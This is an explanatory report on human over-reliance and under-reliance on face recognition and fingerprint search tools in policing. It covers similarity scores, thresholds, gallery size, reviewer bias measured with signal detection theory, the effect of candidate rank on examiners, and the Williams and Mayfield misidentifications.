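# How people over-rely and under-rely on AI identification tools in policing and forensic work

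## What identification tools report and what calibrated reliance means

Police forces, border agencies and forensic laboratories use software to help identify people. The software compares a face, fingerprint or vehicle number plate with stored records and returns a possible identity. A person should check this result before anyone acts on it, but people sometimes accept incorrect results and reject correct ones.

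In a hypothetical case, someone steals a phone from a shop, and the only record is a blurred frame from a ceiling camera. A police analyst crops the face and submits it as the *probe*, the image of the unknown person. The software compares the probe with each photograph in the *gallery*, here two million custody photographs, and gives each comparison a *similarity score* for how alike the two faces are. It then shows the analyst a *candidate list* of the twenty highest-scoring photographs, ranked by score. If the force had set a *threshold*, a minimum score for reporting a match, the analyst might have seen two faces, or none. The thief may be first on the list, or fourteenth, or may have no custody photograph, and the list can look much the same in each case.

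### From photograph to score

The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes three steps in face recognition. First, a detector finds the face and shrinks it to a small square, typically 112 to 256 pixels a side. Next, a neural network trained on labelled photographs of many people turns the square into a list of numbers called a template. Finally, a comparator measures how far apart two templates are, for instance by the angle between them, and converts the distance into a similarity score, which is higher for more similar faces. At 112 pixels a side, skin pores and individual hairs disappear. A human examiner with the original photograph may therefore see a scar or mole that played no part in the score, which is one reason to think a human check could help.

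The simplest use of the comparator is a one-to-one comparison, which checks whether two images come from the same person. A passport gate does this with a traveller's face and passport photograph. The phone theft needed a one-to-many search, in which the software searches a whole gallery for the entries most similar to the probe. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) runs the same kind of search. Its probe is often a latent print, a mark left on a surface that is frequently partial or smudged. Number-plate readers instead convert the image into characters and look those up in a list of wanted vehicles.

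A threshold turns a score into a decision, and the owner of the system chooses where to set it. The choice is usually based on the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. For each of four commercial face algorithms, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, worked out the thresholds that gave false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. Their photographs yielded about nine million comparisons. In a set of that size, the loosest setting would accept roughly 9,000 pairs of different people and the strictest about nine. All four algorithms missed no more than about 1 percent of same-person pairs at any of the settings, but the photographs were cooperative, passport-style portraits. With poor images, a threshold high enough to prevent false matches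 also rejects many same-person pairs. Because the rate applies to each comparison, a false match is also more likely when searching a large gallery.

Criminal investigators usually run face searches without a similarity threshold. According to the National Academies, the software typically returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, whatever their scores. If the culprit is not in the gallery, the software still returns a list, and everyone on it is the wrong person. Its false positive rate for such searches is therefore 100 percent, and the reviewer alone is responsible for rejecting innocent people.

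Searching without a strict threshold can preserve leads when the photograph is poor. With good photographs, the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right person in a gallery of 12 million in 99.9 percent of searches. In a test with one heavily blurred photograph and a gallery of the same size, most algorithms failed, but one ranked the right person 16th and another 42nd. A strict threshold would have removed both leads. Without one, the reviewer has to rule out 15 or 41 innocent people before reaching the right face.

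### Why 93 percent is not a chance of identity

Some systems show the similarity score as a percentage, and an officer may read "93 percent match" as a 93 percent chance that the two photographs show the same person. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed over an arrest that followed a face search, warns against reading a 93 percent match this way. The complaint is a plaintiff's document, but the National Academies also say that similarity scores are not probabilities, likelihoods or percentage matches.

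Part of the trouble is that each developer picks its own scale. Many use 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, but others use 0 to 19,000, 2 to 3, or 0.6 to 0.9. Developers also spread scores differently within their range, and some place nearly all different-person pairs near the bottom and nearly all same-person pairs near the top. No standard governs the range or the spread, so a score of 93 can mean entirely different things on two products. A low score is also ambiguous, because it can mean that two photographs show different people or that they show the same person but one is badly out of focus.

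The chance that a candidate is the right person depends on facts outside the two images, so putting every product on one scale would not solve the problem. Suppose two police forces use identical software, with these invented error rates. When the culprit is in the gallery, the culprit is the top candidate with a score of 93 or more in 90 of every 100 searches. When the culprit is absent, a look-alike scores 93 or more in 50 of every 100. The first force investigates mostly repeat offenders, so its gallery contains the culprit in 80 of every 100 searches. It gets 72 correct top candidates at that score and 10 wrong ones, so the candidate is the right person 88 percent of the time. The second force's gallery contains the culprit in only 20 of every 100 searches. It gets 18 correct candidates and 40 wrong ones, so the candidate is the right person 31 percent of the time. The same arithmetic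 applies to any real system, and an officer who sees only the score cannot tell which situation applies.

### Trust and reliance

How much an officer trusts identification software is separate from how much they rely on its scores. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour. Drawing on social psychology, Lee and See argue that beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can all lead people to rely on a machine more or less than they trust it. An analyst who distrusts a face search may still accept its top candidate at the end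 of a long shift, and one who trusts it may overrule it because they take pride in their own ability to recognise faces.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley gave the standard names to two failures of reliance. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, and *disuse* is its neglect or underuse. Frequent false alarms commonly cause disuse, they argue, and often occur because designers ignored how rare the thing to be detected was. They use a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator whatever tasks remain. The position of someone reviewing an unthresholded candidate list fits this description fairly well.

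Lee and See give examples of over-reliance and under-reliance from outside policing. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See's remedy is trust that matches what the machine can do, and they distinguish three qualities of such trust. Calibration is the match between trust and capability. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function and moment or just to the system as a whole. All three matter in identification work because capability changes from one search to the next. An analyst who trusts "the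 face system" equally for a sharp frontal portrait and for the blurred frame from the shop may trust it the right amount on average, but too little for the portrait and too much for the blurred frame.

Calibrated reliance means following the machine's answer where it is likely to be right and departing from it where it is likely to be wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who received advice from AI systems and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. A person can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

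### Two error rates

Measuring reliance takes two numbers. The over-reliance rate is the share of the tool's wrong answers that people accept. The under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that people overrule. A single accuracy figure can hide both rates.

In an experiment outside policing, described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right for 75 percent of the cars. People who saw only the system's overall verdict rejected 32 percent of its right answers and accepted 56 percent of its wrong ones. People who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with a written explanation, rejected 23 percent of the right answers and accepted 65 percent of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was higher, at 66.9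 percent compared with 61.8 percent, mostly because they agreed with the system more often and it was usually right. Anyone who followed the advice every time would have been more accurate than either group, at 75 percent, but would also have accepted every wrong answer, an over-reliance rate of 100 percent.

Researchers do not all count over-reliance this way. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the simple definition, under which anyone who ends up with the machine's wrong answer has over-relied. Another ten used a stricter definition, under which a person answers alone, then sees the machine's advice, and has over-relied only if they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The stricter definition responds to a problem that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes. If a person's first answer already agrees with the machine's, nobody can infer reliance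 from the final answer. For example, an analyst who picks the wrong face from the list might have picked it without any ranking or score.

The simple definition still suits identification work better. In the phone theft, the search chose which faces the analyst looked at, so the analyst never gave a first answer. But the simple count has to be compared with the baseline error rate of similar people who judge the same pairs without advice, because only the difference can be attributed to the machine.

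### Discrimination and leaning

A baseline can show that people accept more wrong matches after seeing the machine's answer, but not why. They may have become worse at telling faces apart, or more willing to say "same". Better images or training might help with the first problem but would do little about the second. Researchers can separate the two with signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology.

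The theory assumes that every pair of images gives the reviewer an impression of likeness. Same-person pairs give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, each spread in a bell curve of equal width. The reviewer answers "same" whenever the impression passes some private cut-off, which works much like the machine's threshold. Let H be the rate of "same" answers to same-person pairs and F the rate of "same" answers to different-person pairs. Let z be the inverse normal function, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. Then:

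d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A reviewer with a d′ of zero is guessing. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. The reviewer leans towards "same" if c is negative and towards "different" if it is positive.

In a hypothetical test, an operator judges 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs. Working alone, the operator answers "same" for 80 of the same-person pairs and 20 of the different-person pairs. When the screen shows "match" beside every pair, those numbers rise to 90 and 40.

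| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Told "match" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 |

Sensitivity has fallen by less than a tenth, while the operator's leaning has gone from none to a clear preference for "same". The operator can tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs nearly as well as before, but now needs less similarity to judge two faces the same person. Here F is also the over-reliance rate, because "match" is wrong for every different-person pair. The under-reliance rate is 1 − H, or 10 percent. The baseline shows that 20 of the 40 wrong acceptances would have happened without the advice. The advice caused the other 20, which are examples of automation bias, which means giving automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants.

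The used-car results are similar. If we use the share of right advice that people followed as H and the share of wrong advice they followed as F, the fuller display raises d′ only from 0.31 to 0.38, while it lowers c from −0.31 to −0.56.

Real face comparisons show that sensitivity can also change when the pairs get harder. Edakoth and colleagues gave 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs without telling them what any algorithm had concluded. The volunteers recognised 67 percent of the same-person pairs. They wrongly answered "same" to 8.5 percent of the different-person pairs that passed only the loosest threshold, and to 21 percent of those that passed a much stricter one. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.81 for the first group of pairs and 1.24 for the second. Response bias fell from 0.46 to 0.18 but still favoured "different", perhaps partly because nine of every twelve pairs showed different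 people and the volunteers came to expect it. The figures are a useful baseline for unaided reviewers looking at good photographs, but they do not show how the same people would have answered with "match" on the screen.

### What each mistake costs

Accepting a wrong match can put an innocent person under suspicion or in jail, and rejecting a correct one can leave the culprit unidentified. Both can happen at once if the culprit is on the candidate list and the analyst picks someone else.

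The right value of c depends on the purpose. For the invented operator, the word "match" led to 20 more wrong identifications and 10 fewer missed ones. With equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, that change is worthwhile only if a miss does more than twice as much harm as a false identification. Candidate lists are rarely this balanced. If only 10 of every 100 proposals show the right person, the same change in behaviour adds 18 wrong identifications and one correct one.

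The National Academies make the same point about machines, that the right threshold depends on the images and on the relative harm of the two errors. A casino that checks its customers against a list of known cheats needs a high threshold, because almost no customers are on the list. A detective looking for a first lead can tolerate many wrong faces, provided the next step is a discreet check of where each person was that day. If the next step is an arrest, a false identification does far more harm, and an analyst who leaned towards "same" to avoid missing a lead has set the threshold too low for that decision.

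## How a database search produces convincing look-alikes

The culprit may not be on a candidate list, and everyone else on it is innocent. They are listed because their photographs resemble the probe more closely than almost all the others in the gallery. These entries are *close non-matches*, meaning that they look very like the probe but come from the wrong person. Fingerprint searches also produce close non-matches.

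### Why a resemblance means less after a search

Suppose a detective investigating the phone theft already suspects a man because a shop assistant saw him with the phone, and then notices that the man looks like the thief in the camera frame. An innocent man would look like the thief only by coincidence, so the likeness adds to the case against him. Now suppose the detective has no suspect, and a search of two million custody photographs returns the same man because he looks like the thief. The search would probably have found someone who closely resembled the thief even if the thief had never been in custody, so the likeness is now much weaker evidence.

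Larger galleries also produce closer look-alikes, for the same reason that the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) measured this with police booking photographs. They searched for each of eight men in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photographs, with his own pictures removed. The top-ranked wrong face had an average similarity score (maximum 1) of 0.18 in the smallest gallery, 0.25 in the middle one and 0.41 in the largest.

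They then asked 104 people to study photographs of one of the men and, after a one-minute break, to look for him among six faces shown one at a time. In line-ups that did not include him, people picked the top-ranked wrong face 8 percent of the time when it came from the gallery of 500, 9 percent for the gallery of 5,000, and 20 percent for the gallery of 24,000. The other five faces came from further down the rankings, and people picked each of them only about 8 percent of the time on average, even in line-ups with a look-alike from the largest gallery.

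All the men were Black. The largest gallery came from a later release of the photograph collection than the other two, so size may not explain the whole jump. The participants worked from memory, whereas a police reviewer has both photographs on the screen. But 24,000 photographs is a very small gallery by police standards.

### First place without a culprit

A database search ranks someone first even when the culprit is not in the gallery. Whether a person ranks high can also depend heavily on which photograph of them the gallery holds, as the case of Robert Williams shows.

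Detroit police wrongly arrested Williams for a theft after a face search with a poor surveillance image. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) describes the search from the court documents. Two algorithms compared the image with about 49 million photographs, and each returned 243 candidates. One algorithm ranked an expired driving-licence photograph of Williams ninth, and the analyst chose it. The other, older algorithm did not return that photograph, and neither algorithm returned his current licence photograph, which was also in the gallery. An analyst who knew that the current photograph was missing from both lists would have had good reason to doubt the match, despite the expired photograph's high rank.

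A longer list also gives examiners more chances to pick the wrong person. Argueta and colleagues cite an experiment by Heyer and colleagues in which Australian government face examiners reviewed lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. With longer lists, the examiners made more false identifications and found the right person less often.

### How gallery size changes the odds

A threshold shortens the list, but it does not remove the effect of gallery size. In a hypothetical search, the gallery has one million entries and the threshold gives a false match rate of one in a million. The culprit has a 50 percent chance of being in the gallery and, if they are, the search has a 90 percent chance of finding them.

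The average search returns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 true candidates. It also makes about a million comparisons with innocent people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, so it returns one false candidate on average. About 31 percent of candidates are therefore right (45 of every 145). If false matches are independent, about 63 percent of searches return at least one innocent person.

With ten million entries and the same threshold, the average search returns ten false candidates, and only about 4 percent of candidates are right. A larger gallery is more likely to include the culprit, but even if it were certain to, searches would return an average of 0.9 true candidates for every ten false ones, so only about 8 percent of candidates would be right.

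Next, a reviewer checks each candidate. The untrained volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 67 percent of same-person pairs and 21 percent of the hardest different-person pairs. A reviewer with those rates would have this effect:

| Average per search | One million entries | Ten million entries |
|---|---|---|
| True candidates | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| False candidates | 1 | 10 |
| Share of candidates that are right | 31% | 4% |
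| True candidates the reviewer accepts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| False candidates the reviewer accepts | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| Share of accepted candidates that are right | 59% | 13% |

The reviewer improves the odds that a candidate is the culprit by the same factor in both galleries, 67 divided by 21, or about 3.2. This makes an accepted candidate more likely right than wrong in the smaller gallery, but in the larger one, seven out of eight accepted candidates are still innocent. The reviewer also rejects a third of the culprits that the search found.

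The calculation treats everyone in the gallery as equally likely to produce a false match, but most false matches come from people of the same sex, age group and ethnic background as the person in the probe. Argueta and colleagues point out that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but has no noticeable effect on searches for women.

### What the best algorithms achieve

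The false match rate in the example is far too high for the best current software working with good photographs. Most public figures on accuracy come from tests by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the best algorithm in 2025 performed when it searched for a mugshot in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots. With a threshold that let a false match through in 0.3 percent of searches, or roughly one in 530 million comparisons, the algorithm missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches. If the culprit were in the gallery half the time, more than 99 percent of the candidates it returned would be right.

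Face recognition has continued to improve. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a face recognition vendor, announced that its algorithm ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one of a gallery of 12 million people. The company also said it had cut errors by more than 40 percent since its 2025 submission in searches that compare border photographs with visa photographs. The announcement included rankings but no error rates.

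Police searches often lack both the good photograph and the strict threshold that make these results possible. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best mugshot algorithm missed about one match in 500 on mugshots, but about one in 30 when it compared kiosk photographs with visa photographs. Surveillance footage differs from mugshots much more than those photographs do.

In 2014 NIST reported that increasing gallery size tenfold, from 160,000 to 1.6 million images, raised the rate of missed matches by a factor of only about 1.2, so large galleries remain useful for finding people. But that rate does not count the innocent people a search returns, and at a fixed threshold their number grows about tenfold.

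False matches are also more common for some groups than others. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the top algorithm in March 2025 had a false match rate of about one in 50 for West African women over 65, compared with about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The size of the gap is uncertain, because estimates for small groups are noisy and some photographs may be labelled with the wrong name. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company said that, in practice, error rates differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5. But if the gap is anywhere near as large as in NIST's figures, using a single threshold for everyone will produce many more innocent candidates in some searches than in others.

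### How well people reject look-alikes

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reported the first test of people working with candidate lists from a real identification system. The Australian passport office used the system to catch people applying for a second passport under a false name. For each applicant, the system searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight closest faces. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They also shuffled the order of the faces.

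Students gave the right answer for 45 percent of lists when the applicant was an adult, 41 percent for adolescents and 39 percent for children. White and colleagues then gave a similar test, with 18 seconds for each list, to passport staff and a new group of 48 untrained people. The 24 passport officers who used the software in their daily work were right 48 percent of the time, the same as the untrained group. Seven specialist face examiners were right 69 percent of the time. Officers with more years in the job did no better than newer ones.

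These scores were much worse than in an earlier experiment by Bruce and colleagues, where people made errors on 30 percent of line-ups of ten faces. One reason is that Bruce and colleagues used photographs taken minutes apart, while the adults' passport photographs were taken nearly ten years apart on average. Ageing makes it harder to recognise an applicant who is on the list, but it cannot explain the mistakes people made when the applicant was not on the list, which were about as common. White and colleagues concluded that faces chosen by software from a huge database were easier to mistake for the applicant than faces chosen by people from a small one.

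Another result may point the same way, although the study was not designed to test this. People usually find faces of another ethnic group harder to match, but participants did slightly better with non-white applicants (52 percent) than with white ones (48 percent). White and colleagues suggest this may be because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so a search for a white applicant had a much larger pool of similar faces to draw on.

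The passport software predates deep learning, the training of large neural networks that produced most of the later gains in accuracy. In 2024, Clothier, Michalski and colleagues tested whether better software makes the reviewer's work easier, in *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse*. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary, reviewers made more errors on candidate lists from newer algorithms, based on deep learning, than on lists from older ones. They were less likely to pick the right person when that person was on the list, and less likely to reject the whole list when the person was absent.

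The likely reason is that a weak algorithm fills part of its list with faces that a person can dismiss at a glance, whereas a strong one finds people who look like the probe. This does not make the older algorithm the better choice, because it leaves the culprit off the list more often. But an agency that upgrades its software cannot assume that its reviewers will keep catching the same share of false candidates.

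### Stricter thresholds and equally accurate algorithms

Edakoth and colleagues studied the same problem with current commercial software, showing reviewers one pair of faces at a time. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work. They sorted each algorithm's false matches into three bands. The lowest held pairs that passed a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000 but failed at one in 10,000, and the highest held pairs that passed at one in 100,000 but failed at one in a million. They took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band so that reviewers faced the hardest cases. Each of the 801 volunteers rated twelve pairs from a single algorithm on a seven-point scale, where "not sure" counted as "different".

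The volunteers' sensitivity (d′) was 1.70 in the middle band, nearly as high as in the lowest, but fell to 1.24 in the highest. Although they still caught 79 percent of the algorithms' mistakes in that band, the mistakes that remained under a stricter threshold were harder to catch.

A stricter threshold is still worth having. In the study's nine million comparisons, about 8,100 pairs would fall in the lowest band and about 80 in the highest. If reviewers accepted 8.5 percent of the pairs in the lowest band and 21 percent of those in the highest, they would let through about 690 false matches from the first and 17 from the second. But it would be a mistake to expect the human check to work as well under a strict threshold as it did on easier pairs.

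The four algorithms were about equally accurate by the usual measures, but people found some algorithms' false matches harder to reject than others'. The table gives results for the highest band, with the false acceptance rate calculated from the published d′ and c.

| Algorithm | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.31 | 0.32 | 16% |
| B | 1.19 | 0.12 | 24% |
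| C | 1.06 | 0.02 | 29% |
| D | 1.44 | 0.25 | 17% |

Reviewers accepted nearly twice as many of algorithm C's false matches as of A's or D's. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely on much the same facial features as people do, and so make similar mistakes. They recommend that agencies test how well reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes before buying it. This is sensible, but the evidence for ranking these four products is weak. About 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, but each figure for false acceptances is based on only three pairs of faces, so a few unusually similar strangers could account for much of the difference.

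Several of the study's other limits probably made the volunteers more accurate than police reviewers would be. The photographs were good portraits of only about 2,000 people, a far smaller pool of potential look-alikes than a police gallery. None of the false matches scored above the one-in-a-million threshold, whereas every false candidate in the base-rate example does, so a reviewer might well accept more than 21 percent of those candidates. The volunteers also never saw the algorithm's answer, which can sway a reviewer. Trained examiners, though, would probably do better than the volunteers. The volunteers judged single pairs, but Edakoth and colleagues expect the same decline with candidate lists.

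### Poor images

The poor quality of surveillance images changes which errors facial recognition software makes. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated artificial faces, varied their contrast, brightness, blur, pose and resolution, and searched for them in galleries of 167 faces using a widely used open-source algorithm and a fixed threshold. Blur and low resolution caused the most missed matches. False matches were much rarer and generally peaked when the images were close to their original quality, although low contrast and excessive brightness could also produce many of them. According to Cuellar and colleagues, the peak occurs because damage to an image lowers its similarity to every face, so fewer wrong faces pass the threshold.

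This protection depends on the threshold, which most police searches lack. The small gallery of artificial faces is also weak evidence of how close a look-alike a search of millions of real people would find.

The reviewer has to work with the same poor image. Merino and colleagues tested 100 untrained people on 320 pairs of police booking photographs. Half the pairs showed the same person. One photograph in each pair was shrunk so that the pupils were only 5 to 30 pixels apart. According to US forensic guidance, face recognition systems typically work better when the pupils are 64 to 128 pixels apart. Participants had 15 seconds to answer "yes", "probably yes", "unsure", "probably not" or "no".

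| Pixels between pupils | People's accuracy | People's certainty | Algorithm's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

The certainty score gives full marks for a plain "yes" or "no", half marks for a "probably" and nothing for "unsure". Between 30 and 10 pixels, people's accuracy fell to chance, but their certainty hardly changed. They answered slightly faster at 10 pixels than at 30. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the image was good enough to judge. "Unsure" never counted as correct, so the 35.9 percent at 5 pixels does not mean that people were systematically wrong.

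At 10 pixels between the eyes, the algorithm was still right about 95 percent of the time. The test images were clean frontal portraits that the researchers had shrunk. Real surveillance images would be harder because they also have blur, shadow and awkward angles. Still, the result shows that an image can hold enough information for software but too little for an untrained person. When an untrained reviewer agrees with the algorithm on such an image, that adds almost nothing to its answer, and when the reviewer disagrees, they are more likely to reject a correct match than to catch a false one. Before running a search, an agency can count the pixels between the eyes and decide whether a reviewer's agreement should count as a second opinion.

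## How fingerprint examiners use ranked candidate lists

Fingerprint examiners are trained specialists who follow a set method, and in tests they are usually better at rejecting look-alikes than the untrained volunteers who took part in most of the face studies. But they also work from ranked candidate lists, and an experiment conducted during real casework found that a candidate print's position on the list affects what examiners conclude about it.

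### From smudge to conclusion

Suppose the phone thief also left a smudged fingerprint on the shop's glass counter. Most examiners would examine this latent print using ACE-V, which stands for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification.

In the analysis, an examiner first decides whether the print is clear enough to use. If it is not, the examiner records it as having no value and stops. Otherwise, the examiner, software, or both mark its minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. Gibb and Riemen (2023) explain in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* that a full rolled fingerprint has 40 to 100 minutiae. A latent print is always partial, so it usually has fewer. The AFIS then searches the gallery for prints whose minutiae form a similar pattern.

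The AFIS returns a list ranked by similarity score, and the examiner typically compares the latent print with the top 10 to 20 candidates. To compare two prints, the examiner memorises a small group of minutiae in the latent print, looks for the same group in the candidate's print, and repeats this with other groups. The examiner then reaches one of three conclusions: identification (same finger), exclusion (different fingers) or inconclusive. The United States has no fixed minimum number of matching minutiae, although some examiners informally look for 7 to 12. If nobody on the list matches, the examiner can mark the minutiae differently and search again.

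In verification, a second examiner repeats the work. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports that US professional guidelines required verification for identifications but left it optional for exclusions and inconclusive results. A false exclusion can therefore result from one examiner's mistake, while a false identification requires a second examiner to make the same mistake. If the first examiner wrongly excludes the phone thief, probably nobody will look at that pair of prints again.

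Each step depends on the examiner's judgement. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, described one laboratory's casework in 2018. Examiners there judged about 45 percent of prints good enough to search, and about one search in five produced a possible match. But one examiner reported a possible match in 13.3 percent of searches and another in 27.1 percent. Some of the gap may be because they had different kinds of cases.

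### Moving the true match

Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether the order of a candidate list influences examiners. They gave 23 latent print examiners a total of 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 entries, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. Some lists included the true match, which the researchers placed first, last or close to either end.

Examiners were more likely to miss the true match, either by excluding it or by calling it inconclusive, when it was lower on the list. False identifications were more likely at the top of the list, and examiners made them even when the true match was further down. Each of those errors implicated the wrong person and left the right one unidentified.

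Examiners also spent longer on whichever print was first, according to a later summary by Stewart and Kukucka (2025) in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Dror and Wertheim (2011) reported in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* that the similarity scores made no difference. The order influenced the examiners, so hiding only the scores would probably not have helped.

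The experiment is strong evidence that rank affects examiners' decisions, because the examiners were professionals doing their usual work and the researchers knew the right answers. It is weaker evidence of how many errors rank causes in everyday casework, because the researchers moved true matches down the list. This made rank a less reliable guide than it normally is and gave examiners who trusted it more chances to make mistakes.

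### Why trusting rank causes both errors

Examiners have good reason to pay attention to rank. Gibb and Riemen give the example of an accurate AFIS that puts 95 percent of the matches it finds in first place. They warn that examiners may then pay less attention to lower-ranked candidates or skip them.

Suppose a laboratory with such a system runs 100 searches, each returning 15 candidates, and 20 of the lists include the true match, roughly the rate at the laboratory CSAFE described. Suppose also that the true match is first on 19 of those lists and lower down on the other. Then 19 percent of first-place candidates are right, compared with one of the 1,400 lower candidates. It makes sense to start at the top, but 81 of the 100 first-place candidates are still the wrong person. An examiner who has learned that nearly all matches come first can easily assume, wrongly, that a first-place candidate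 is almost certainly a match.

Rank also adds less evidence than it may seem to. The AFIS puts a print first because its minutiae resemble those of the latent print, and the examiner then compares many of the same minutiae. An examiner who treats first place as a further reason to identify the person is largely counting the same resemblance twice.

Examiners who trust rank over-rely on the AFIS at the top of the list, where they accept a wrong candidate on too little evidence. Further down, they under-rely on it by ignoring a correct candidate. In signal detection terms, they lean towards "same" for the first candidate and "different" for the last. If response bias (c) were −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the last, the average would be zero, and a laboratory that measured only the average would conclude that its examiners had no bias.

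Telling examiners to trust the AFIS less could therefore make matters worse. They might become more careful with the first candidate but even quicker to dismiss the twelfth. They need to apply the same standard of evidence to every candidate, whatever its rank.

### How examiners overlook a true match

Eye movements give some clues about why examiners miss true matches. Busey, Heise and colleagues recorded where 121 examiners looked during 1,444 comparisons (*Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, 2021). They chose mostly difficult pairs on which examiners in earlier studies had disagreed or made mistakes. They counted a missed identification whenever an examiner excluded a same-finger pair or called it inconclusive.

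Some examiners missed the match because they barely compared the prints. Every correct identification took at least 20 seconds, and the examiner spent at least 15 percent of that time closely comparing details back and forth. In 39 comparisons of two prints from the same finger, the examiner fell short of one of these minimums, and all 39 ended in a missed identification. These comparisons involved 29 different examiners, so the problem was not limited to a few careless people.

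In other cases the examiner looked in the wrong place. Busey and colleagues estimated which areas of the two prints each examiner was trying to match, and how far those areas were from the places that really corresponded. The average error was more than five ridge widths in 151 comparisons, and 83 percent of these ended in a missed identification.

Only 9 percent of all missed identifications came from the very brief or superficial comparisons, and 29 percent came from those with large position errors. In many of the rest, the examiners' eye movements were similar to those of examiners who answered correctly. Those who missed the identification may have seen the same details but mistaken a distortion for a real difference, or wanted more matching minutiae before making an identification.

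The volunteers in this study saw one pair of prints at a time, not a candidate list, so the results do not directly show how rank affects attention. But they suggest how an examiner could miss a match near the bottom of a list. An examiner who expects the twelfth candidate to be wrong and gives it ten seconds is very unlikely to identify a difficult print correctly.

### The search that found Brandon Mayfield

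The best-known false identification from an AFIS search is that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. An FBI examiner searched one of the prints against the FBI's criminal file, and the AFIS returned 20 candidates, including Mayfield.

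The examiner identified Mayfield as the source of the print, a second examiner verified the identification, and the head of their unit agreed. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office, but found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings. On 6 May, after journalists began asking about an American suspect, agents arrested him as a material witness, someone whose testimony a court wants to secure. On 19 May a court-appointed expert also concluded that the print was his. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that they had identified an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source of the print. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

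In 2004 the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield as the source of a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings, which was later matched to Ouhnane Daoud. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*, published by the US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General in 2006, separates what the computer search contributed from what the examiners did afterwards. Daoud's prints were not in the database, so every candidate on the list was wrong. The search worked as intended, returning the most similar prints it could find, and Mayfield's was an unusually close non-match. Ten of the minutiae (ridge details) that examiners used to identify him were in the same positions on Daoud's print. The Inspector General found no systematic research on how often two people's prints are this similar, but called it extremely unusual based on examiners' reports.

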